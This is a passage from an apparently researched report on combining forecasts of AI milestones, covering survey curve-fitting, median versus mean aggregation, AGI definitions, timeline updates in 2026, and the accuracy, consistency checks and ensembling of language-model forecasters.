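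The usual distance measure also understates incoherence about rare events. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to a catastrophe from any cause and 3% to one caused by AI is badly incoherent, but her $\iota$ is only 0.014, so with $\beta = 10$ she gets a weight of 0.87. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to a narrower one gets a weight of 0.49. For small probabilities, an analyst could measure the distance in log-odds instead, though the experiments above did not test this.

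A survey can get usable linked answers with few extra questions. Olson and Karvetski (2013) found in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting* that two additional judgments per question were enough for a significant improvement over a plain average. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the extra questions could ask for the probability of a catastrophe in which AI plays no part and the probability of a catastrophe of either kind. If the definitions exclude any overlap, the first two answers should add up to the third. The survey should ask the same people all three questions, spaced far apart.

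## Turning answers about dates into one arrival curve

Averaging, extremizing and weighting all start with one probability per forecaster, but a planner who wants to know when a milestone will arrive needs an arrival curve, with a probability for every year. The AI Impacts survey asks each respondent for only three points on that curve, and analysts fill in the rest. Depending on how they do this and which question they use, the 2023 survey gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, 2073 or 2110.

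### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts built its combined forecast in three steps:

1. Write each respondent's answers as three points. One researcher might give a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
2. Fit a smooth curve to each person's points.
3. For each year, take the arithmetic average of all the curves.

The fitting step is necessary because half of the researchers gave dates and the other half gave probabilities, and the two kinds of answer can't be averaged until each person has a full curve. Comparing surveys raises the same problem, since "within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the 2016 survey and by 2043 in the 2023 one.

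AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, whose curve is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here $t$ is the number of years from the survey, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. The scale $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape $k$ sets how lopsided it is. With only these two numbers to adjust, the curve can usually match two of a respondent's points but not all three.

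*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers on FAOL in the 2016 survey: a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. Changing the scale of a gamma curve multiplies all these times by the same factor, so only the shape $k$ affects the ratios between them. $k$ must be about 4.5 for the curve to reach 10% in half the time it takes to reach 50%, but about 3 for it to reach 90% in twice the time it takes to reach 50%. A gamma curve that passes through the first two points gives a 95% chance within 200 years, not 90%.

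The original analysis chose the curve with the smallest squared error, where $p_i$ is the respondent's probability at year $t_i$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \left(p_i - F(t_i)\right)^2$$

Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve cannot match all three points, minimizing squared error tends to fit two of them closely and ignore the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is about the same as for a fitted value of 80%, because both miss by about ten percentage points. But the fitted curve is a very different forecast from the respondent's, since it raises the odds from 9:1 to about 7,000:1.

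He recommends log loss instead:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3} \left[\,p_i \ln F(t_i) + (1-p_i)\ln\left(1-F(t_i)\right)\right]$$

For the 150-year answer, a fitted value of 90% gives the lowest possible loss, 0.325. A fitted value of 80% raises the loss by 0.04, and 99.98% raises it by more than 0.5. Log loss therefore favors a curve that comes reasonably close to all three points.

He also replaced the gamma distribution with "flexible" curves, which pass through all three points exactly. The method for fitting them is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves with his code. Even a flexible curve goes beyond what the respondent said, because three answers do not determine the probabilities between and after them.

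Fitting curves by squared error gave extremely bad fits for more than 15% of the answers, but the average curve hardly moved when Adamczewski switched to log loss, flexible curves or other standard distributions. He suggests that this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he does not fully understand it. A bad fit matters more to an analyst who needs one person's curve, for instance to score that person's forecasts or check them for coherence.

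### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Once every forecaster has a curve, an analyst can combine the curves in two directions. She can pick a year and average the probabilities, or pick a probability and average the years. Suppose three forecasters spread their probability evenly over different periods, A over 2028 to 2038, B over 2030 to 2050 and C over 2040 to 2140:

| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
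|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2029 | 2033 | 2037 |
| Forecaster B | 2032 | 2040 | 2048 |
| Forecaster C | 2050 | 2090 | 2130 |
| Average of the probabilities at each year | 2031 | 2040 | 2110 |
| Average of the years at each probability | 2037 | 2054 | 2072 |
| Median | 2032 | 2040 | 2048 |

Averaging the probabilities keeps the disagreement visible. The combined curve reaches 90% only in 2110 because C thinks a later date is quite possible. Averaging the years instead produces a curve that is hard to defend, because it gives a probability below 50% for 2050 even though A and B are certain that the milestone will have arrived by then.

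Averaging years also fails on the survey's real answers, because they can't go below zero but have no upper limit. Among researchers who gave dates for HLMI, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. About 850 people gave dates for HLMI, so a single answer of a million years would add more than 1,000 years to their mean.

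The log-odds average fails for a different reason. For nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. A single 0% or 100% forces the log-odds average to that same value, and if both occur the average is undefined. Rounding is a bigger problem near 100%, because computers can store a probability of $10^{-18}$ but round $1 - 10^{-18}$ to 1. Better software could fix the rounding, but many respondents typed 0% or 100% themselves. At least half of those who gave probabilities for FAOL within 10 years answered 0%.

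Adamczewski tried replacing extreme values with a floor and a ceiling, but the result depends heavily on the limits chosen. Suppose 60% of respondents give a milestone a 0% chance of arriving by some year and the other 40% give it 50%. The arithmetic average is 20%. The log-odds average is 21% with a floor of 10%, 6% with a floor of 1%, and 1.6% with a floor of 0.1%. In the survey data, the arithmetic average was roughly equal to a log-odds average with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%. He considers these limits too severe, since the survey asked people when the chance would be 10% and 90%.

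That left the arithmetic average of probabilities and the median. Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether you take the median probability in each year or the median year for each probability. He thought this was probably a theorem but had not proved it. For an odd number of steadily rising curves, the proof is short. Let $t$ be the median of the years in which the curves reach 50%. One curve is at exactly 50% in year $t$, half of the others are at 50% or higher, and the other half are at 50% or lower. The median probability in year $t$ is therefore 50%, and the same argument works for any other probability. With an even number of curves, the two methods can give different results. For two forecasters the median is the mean, but in a survey of hundreds the difference between the methods is negligible.

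He rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and there are good reasons for doubt. In every case he plotted, the median curve starts below the average curve and ends above it, so it expresses more certainty about the date. The median can also hide the views of a large minority. If 55% of respondents are nearly sure that a milestone will arrive by 2100 and 45% are nearly sure that it won't, the median is close to 100% and the arithmetic average is about 55%. If a tenth of all respondents switched from the first view to the second, the median would fall to nearly 0%, but the average only to about 45%. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 are split in much this way. The arithmetic average is therefore the safer choice for a planner.

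### Which choices moved the dates

The table compares the original method with Adamczewski's preferred one, which also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers.

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, arithmetic average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, arithmetic average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

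His 2110 for FAOL is six years earlier than the published figure of 2116.

Most of the difference comes from merging the questions and taking the median. An equal-weight arithmetic average of the two original curves would give (80% + 50%) / 2 = 65% by 2110, but his merged curve reaches 80% in 2103. The flexible curves have little effect, so the median must account for most of this gap. The median also makes the merged forecast look more certain than either original forecast. The 20% and 80% years are 79 years apart for HLMI, almost 800 for FAOL and 55 for the merged curve. Combining two groups that disagree should widen this range.

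Adamczewski is much more confident about another change, showing how far the respondents disagree. The earlier plots showed a 95% bootstrap interval around the average curve, calculated by repeatedly drawing random samples from the respondents and recomputing the average. This interval shows how much the average depends on who happened to answer, and it is narrow because so many people responded. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion, but a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot.

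The middle half of respondents, shaded in his plot, give probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. He advises against reporting only the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and suggests saying that AI researchers give full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### One estimate or two

Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers before taking the median. More than twice as many people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight.

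His main argument for merging is that readers will remember only one number. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) also favors HLMI. It gives 2059 as its main date and admits that this "biasedly" leaves out the answers about FAOL.

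He also points out that the original analysis had already merged the two answer formats, despite the large gap between their results. Anyone who objects to merging answers that disagree should therefore separate the formats too.

This argument is weaker than it looks because HLMI and FAOL may be different events. The two formats are about the same event, so a gap between them must come from how people answer, but a gap between HLMI and FAOL may not. Only the HLMI forecast is conditional on no major disruption of science, so the merged curve mixes a conditional forecast with an unconditional one. It also gives the two questions equal weight, although nobody has shown that their answers are equally good.

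Merging the curves loses much of the information. Someone who reads only "20% by 2048" will not learn that the original method gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Analysts who use the forecasts in decisions should keep the curves separate, since they can always merge them later. The merged figure is better suited to a news story with room for only one forecast.

AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later surveys, so comparing dates between survey years is risky. AI Impacts calls its 2024 results "sooner than we thought", but measuring how much sooner requires applying the same method to both surveys. On the 2023 answers alone, changing the method and merging the questions moved the 50% year from 2047 to 2073. That 26-year shift is twice the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Adamczewski's code is public, so anyone can rerun the 2023 answers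 with the newer settings.

### Leaving room for "never"

A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent a chance that a milestone never comes. Asking for dates has the same problem. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do every job cannot name the year by which the chance is 90%, because no such year exists. Some researchers who answered with enormous numbers of years may have been trying to say this. Researchers who gave probabilities could express the belief, but the gamma curve fitted to their answers still approached 100%.

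This affects the FAOL curve most. According to Adamczewski, FAOL is nearly certain by 2500 on most respondents' curves, but not on those of a sizeable minority. The minority's curves lower the average, so it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

An analyst can fix this by separating the question of whether the milestone will arrive from the question of when:

$$F(t) = (1-\nu)\,G(t)$$

Here $\nu$ is the chance that the milestone never arrives, and $G(t)$ is the arrival curve on the assumption that it does.

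The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for both parts in April and May 2026. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. Multiplying the experts' conditional forecasts by the 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists gives the overall ones:

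| Deadline | Assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. The correction is larger for later dates. With straight lines between all the points, the year when the overall chance reaches 25% moves from 2039 to about 2042, and the year when it reaches 75% moves from 2065 to about 2091. The last figure is rough because the survey gives no dates between 2065 and 2100.

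Multiplying the medians is only an approximation, as it was for Carlsmith's premises. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%. If their chances of AGI by 2050, given that it arrives before 2100, are 80%, 50% and 20%, their overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 76%, 40% and 8%. The median is 40%, the same as the product of the two medians. If the conditional chances are in the opposite order, the overall chances are 19%, 40% and 32%, and the median is 32%. The approximation is therefore good if experts who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner. That seems plausible, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

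The curve is still hard to interpret because the remaining 20% covers both AGI that arrives after 2100 and AGI that never arrives. The forecast is also for when the panel will agree that a system qualifies, which could be years after the system goes on sale if experts disagree about it.

### Putting different definitions on one scale

Averaging the LEAP forecast with other AGI forecasts makes sense only if they describe the same event, and forecasters define human-level AI in different ways:

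| Milestone | How much work | How well | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasible, even if nobody has built it. Assumes no major disruption of science |
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at up to five times the cost | On sale, and most of the panel agrees |
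| FutureSearch's shared definition | Most purely cognitive labor | Better quality, speed and cost than humans | None stated |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all tasks | Better than top human experts | None stated |

The names often get separated from their definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses the survey's results using a much weaker standard for HLMI than the survey's own, describing it as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

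An analyst can start by working out which milestones imply others. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do the work in LEAP's definition of AGI, so that AGI should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. But the HLMI curve from late 2023 gives 50% by 2047, and the LEAP figures from spring 2026 give about 40% by 2050. Although no forecaster gave both answers, an analyst who adopted both would be incoherent unless other differences between the questions explain the gap. They might, because LEAP's AGI must also be on sale and convince the panel, and the HLMI forecast assumes no major disruption. "Better than human workers" may also be a lower standard than beating a professional at the 90th percentile.

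If one milestone usually follows another after a delay of $d$ years, the analyst can move the arrival curve for the earlier one by that much. If the delay is uncertain, she can average over the possible delays:

$$F_{\text{later}}(t) = \sum_j w_j\, F_{\text{earlier}}(t - d_j)$$

Here $w_j$ is the probability that the delay is $d_j$ years. Suppose the earlier milestone has a 10% chance by 2030, 40% by 2035 and 50% by 2040, and the delay is equally likely to be 0, 5 or 10 years. The later milestone then has a (50% + 40% + 10%) / 3 = 33% chance by 2040. A fixed delay of 5 years would give 40%. The formula assumes that the delay does not depend on when the earlier milestone arrives. The best source for estimating the delays is forecasters who gave dates for both milestones.

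FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) uses a simpler method, putting forecasts from 15 people and groups on one chart under its shared definition without adjusting the dates. FutureSearch admits that the definition is a stretch for some of them, and includes those it judged close enough. The chart is therefore a poor guide to whether one forecaster expects AGI before another, but it is better evidence of how each forecaster's views changed, as long as they kept the same definition.

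### Forecasts that moved during 2026

On FutureSearch's chart, several forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The LEAP panel also came to expect a larger impact from AI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's impact by 2040 on a Forecasting Research Institute scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" and 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

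The largest change came in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The AI Futures Project published the update less than three months after its previous forecasts, in which the most bullish author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this milestone a 50% chance before 2029. In the update, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

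Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI was causing most of the acceleration. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

The 2027 date in these forecasts also rests on a hidden assumption that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a planner gives the milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely and would delay it past that year, her overall probability is 0.75 × 70% = 52.5%. The milestone's label also matters, because a superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone than AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously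 wrong’*, reports experts' warnings that "superintelligent AI" may arrive as soon as 2027.

Analysts who combine forecasts made at different times also have to bring the older ones up to date. If a milestone has not arrived by year $s$, the rules of probability change its arrival curve to

$$F(t \text{ given not by } s) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}$$

The 2023 survey forecast a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If HLMI has not arrived by 2027, the chance by 2047 falls to (50 − 10) / 90 = 44%. This calculation accounts only for the passage of time and always lowers the probability. In 2026, new evidence led forecasters to raise their probabilities, so the formula alone would have moved the old curve the wrong way. When the same people have forecast again, their latest answers should replace the earlier ones.

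Even recent answers may lag behind the evidence. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next update, because if they can, they should make the change now. By the same test, if a panel's forecasts have moved earlier several times in a row, an analyst has some reason to think the current curve is still too late. But a run like this can also happen by chance, and it does not show how far to move the curve.

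## Language models as forecasters

Expert surveys are slow and expensive, and each respondent answers only a few questions. A language model can answer the same question every day, in any wording and under any condition, so it could fill many of the gaps in surveys. Its answers are useful only if they are accurate, and models contradict themselves too.

### How models compare with skilled humans

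ForecastBench scores give equal weight to dataset questions, which ask how a published series such as a share price will move, and market questions, which come from forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the most accurate of these. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

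FutureEval, Metaculus' tournament series, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of bots, which are programs that forecast with language models. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{b}{h}$$

where $b$ and $h$ are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. The table gives the average scores that Wilson reports. The last column shows what each score would mean on a question where the professionals gave the actual outcome 50%.

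| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability if professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes three safeguards. The questions are about future events, Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and it chooses the ten bots by their scores on other questions, so luck on the shared questions cannot affect the selection. Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

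de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind over the same period. In 2025 he had written that the best models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close, and bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone. He works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

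Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first objects to ForecastBench's human baseline. The superforecasters' answers date from July 2024, so the benchmark needs a statistical adjustment to compare them with models answering later questions. The superforecasters also rarely updated their forecasts and mostly worked alone, although they do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds a remark from the LEAP panel that a system will eventually beat the human score by chance, because multiple systems enter every two weeks.

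Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer. One of its arguments is also out of date, because the large lead it cites for Metaculus' professional forecasters had almost vanished by spring 2026.

Copying market prices is a more serious problem when language models forecast AI milestones, because a model that mostly repeats prices has little to go on for a milestone in 2050 that nobody trades. When GPT-4.5 was given the current market prices on ForecastBench, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

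### Measuring contradictions by a trader's profit

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the search for contradictions in a model's forecasts:

1. Take a question, such as whether a company will release a certain system by 2030.
2. Have a language model write linked questions, such as the opposite event, a paraphrase, a combination with another event, or a conditional version.
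3. Put each question to the forecasting model separately, so that it cannot see its other answers.
4. Calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

The calculation treats the model's probabilities as prices offered by a market maker who puts up $1. A trader who moves a price from $f$ to $p$ earns $\ln(p/f)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$ if it does not. The measure of incoherence is the largest total profit that she can be sure of, whichever possible world turns out to be real:

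$$V = \max_{p}\; \min_{\text{worlds}}\; \sum_i \begin{cases} \ln(p_i/f_i) & \text{if event } i \text{ happens} \\ \ln\dfrac{1-p_i}{1-f_i} & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The trader moves the first price to 45% and the second to 55%, and earns about one cent whatever happens. Her new price for the event is the log-odds average of 50% and the 40% that the second answer implies, so for this check her prices match those that the log-odds version of repair would give.

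If a model instead gives an event 89% and its opposite 1%, the total again misses 100% by ten points, but the trader earns 5.7 cents because the measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. This sensitivity makes the measure suitable for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to models from 2024, using 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a program wrote from news articles. They counted a check as failed if the trader could make at least one cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the checks on opposites for the platform questions and 56% of the checks on paraphrases.

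### How well consistency predicts accuracy

Because all these questions had resolved, Paleka and colleagues could compare each model's incoherence with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means models that contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
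| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Combination | $P(A \text{ and } B)$ is no higher than either, and at least $P(A) + P(B) - 1$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \text{ given } A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Scenarios | $P(A)$ is the weighted average of its conditional probabilities | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicts accuracy best, perhaps because a model cannot pass it with a simple trick. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites, paraphrases and scenarios, but it fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

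Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks. A different measure of incoherence, based on how far the answers are from those a coherent forecaster would give by sampling possible worlds, had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. But these figures come from a small group of models and from questions that resolved within months.

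### Why forcing consistency may not help

Even if incoherent models are less accurate, making a model more coherent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, using a program that generated linked questions, found the trader's best prices and used them as the new forecasts. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

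Even making a model's forecasts more consistent takes repeated adjustment. Suppose a model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase of it 60%, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%. Combining each forecast with the next gives about 55% for the question and 65% for the first paraphrase, which still conflict.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on a newer model, GPT-5.1. The model had access to a news search and answered 1,587 ForecastBench questions, along with linked questions written by another model. Each group of about seven questions contained the original, its opposite, sometimes a list of exclusive alternatives, and a chain of increasingly broad events. The sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite typically differed from 100% by 22 percentage points. For lists of exclusive alternatives, the typical difference was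 47 points.

These misses are surprisingly large, given that GPT-5.1 can follow the rules. When Yuan and colleagues showed it a whole group of questions at once, listed the rules and asked for consistent answers, its answers satisfied every rule. The contradictions arise because the model answers each question in a separate conversation, with a different search and different reasoning.

They then compared several ways of correcting the original answers:

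| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions among exclusive outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained supervising model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Same, without the original reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Same, with no penalty for contradictions in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent set by squared distance | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
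| Extremizing with $a = \sqrt 3$ | +1.7% | +28% |

The supervising model is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model that the researchers trained on earlier ForecastBench questions. It reads all the forecasts in a group and the reasoning behind each, and gives a new probability for every question. It was rewarded in training for being accurate on questions with known outcomes, following the rules of probability, and staying close to the original forecasts.

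Accuracy and consistency came from different parts of this method. Removing the penalty for contradictions barely changed the Brier score, but removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement. The model apparently improved forecasts by reading the evidence for them. The two methods that enforced perfect consistency improved accuracy only slightly or made it worse. The difference in Brier score between the average of ten runs and the supervising model was small enough that chance could explain it.

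Repairing a linked group of forecasts to the nearest coherent set improves the group's total Brier score, but Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each group, and repair can make an individual forecast worse. In their example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5 points, which is impossible. Repair sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the total squared distance from the truth falls from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first forecast moves from the correct 40% to 45%. The probabilities alone aren't enough to determine which answer to trust, but the model's reasoning sometimes is, for instance if one answer relies on recent polls and the other on last year's news.

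Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about events defined by stock returns and used linear programs to find the largest profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting contradictions in the forecasts. This profit was higher when the events had more logical links between them, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. Two analysts who describe the same AI milestone with different background details might therefore get different forecasts from the same model.

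### Four ways to combine model forecasts

Successful forecasting systems usually combine several answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus of its own and others' tests up to May 2026, found that 86% of the prize-winning bot makers who answered an autumn 2025 survey did so.

The simplest is to run one model several times and average. This removes only the part of the error that changes from run to run. If the runs vary around their own mean with a variance of $v$, averaging $n$ of them lowers the expected Brier score by

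$$v\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

In the test on GPT-5.1, averaging ten runs lowered the score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. This implies that $v$ was about 0.011, so single runs typically differed from their mean by 10 or 11 percentage points. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would have lowered the score only to about 0.1406.

Forecasters can also add different models, whose mistakes may differ. *AI Forecasting in 2026* recommends three to seven runs spread across model families. It also describes bot makers who add a model partly because its errors are less similar to those of the others. In tests by the forecasting company Mantic, for example, the best combination included models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, plus an open model that Mantic had trained itself.

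A supervising model can then read the separate forecasts and reconcile them. The AIA Forecaster (2025), from Bridgewater's AIA Labs, has several agents search for news and forecast independently before a supervisor produces a single answer. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, this approach beat a single agent in two rounds of ForecastBench questions.

The last step is a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which moves the log-odds of the combined forecast $p$ along a straight line:

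$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

An analyst can fit $a$ and $b$ to resolved questions. If $a$ is above 1 and $b$ is zero, this is ordinary extremizing away from 50%. Other values of $b$ extremize away from a different point. The AIA Forecaster uses $a = \sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$ and $b = 0$, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

With these values, a combined forecast of 30% for a milestone becomes 18.7%.

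The AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 0.108 on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Searches on resolved questions can reveal the answer, and the system's developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it on 64 open markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the markets'.

The evidence for extremizing is mixed. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that fitted corrections improved the Brier score of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, and that a 2024 system's score on 177 Metaculus questions improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934. But the fixed correction with $a = \sqrt 3$ made GPT-5.1 less accurate in Yuan and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that they applied it to single runs, where it also magnifies the random error that averaging would have removed. It therefore seems safer to average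 first and then fit the correction to the system in question than to copy a value from another system.

Some bot makers limit how extreme a forecast can be, and among the winners in autumn 2025, those who did tended to score higher. On FutureEval's scoring, a bot that gives an event 1% when the professionals give it 10% gains 9.5 points if the event does not happen and loses 230 if it does. Over 99 questions, one such loss lowers the average by 2.3 points, more than the gap between bots and professionals in summer 2026.

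### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

Wilson reports that in summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The larger team's score is equivalent to giving about 44% to the actual outcome when the professionals gave it 50%.

Adding forecasters helps only if their errors differ. If every bot has the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two bots' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ bots has an error variance of

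$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Suppose each bot is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and $\rho$ is 0.8. The average of ten bots is then typically wrong by 9.06 points, and the average of 274 by 8.95. The extra 264 bots barely reduce the error because the bots make mostly the same mistakes.

Metaculus has not measured this correlation, but it is probably high because bots often search the same news and run the same few models. In the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus' survey, excluding Metaculus itself, all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

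Shared errors explain why a team stops improving as it grows, but not why it gets worse. Metaculus attributes the decline to the weaker bots. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores declined for larger teams, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, so the strong bots can have little effect if most of the bots are weak. If ten good bots give an event 80% and 264 others give it 60%, the team's forecast is 60%. If the event happens, that forecast scores 29 points less than 80% would have. Choosing bots by their record avoids this, but it requires questions that have already resolved. The summer team was selected, so its small gap to the professionals does not show that an average of whatever models are available would do as well.

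### Thousands of linked questions about one milestone

Language models make it practical to check a sparse forecast against many others. Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and a model can answer those questions now. People on forecasting panels rarely get even one consistency check each.

Suppose an analyst wants an arrival curve for one milestone from 2027 to 2050. She could ask a model for the probability that the milestone is reached by the end of each of the 24 years, overall and under slow, moderate and rapid progress, and for the probability of each scenario. The answers to these 99 questions allow 92 checks that the probability doesn't fall from one year to the next, 24 checks that the overall probability is the weighted average of the scenario forecasts, and one check that the scenario probabilities add up to 100%.

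Running each question ten times would produce 990 answers. The top 15 winning bots in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 per question, so 990 answers would cost around $1,400 at that rate.

Repeating the questions also separates random error from framing effects. If single runs vary by about 10.5 points, as GPT-5.1's did, the average of ten typically varies by 3.3. A 28-point gap, like the one in the AI Impacts survey between the probabilities of HLMI and FAOL within 20 years, would then be far too large to be noise. The analyst could also ask the model why it gave different answers, or vary one phrase at a time to find which one causes the gap. The findings would be about the model, though, and human researchers might respond to the wording for other reasons.

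A model that wrongly expects slow progress can give 99 forecasts that pass every consistency check and are still all too low. To train their supervising model, Yuan and colleagues needed questions with known outcomes, which do not exist for 2050. Their model also handles only opposites, mutually exclusive alternatives and chains of successively broader events, so it cannot do the scenario checks above.

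### Conditional forecasts

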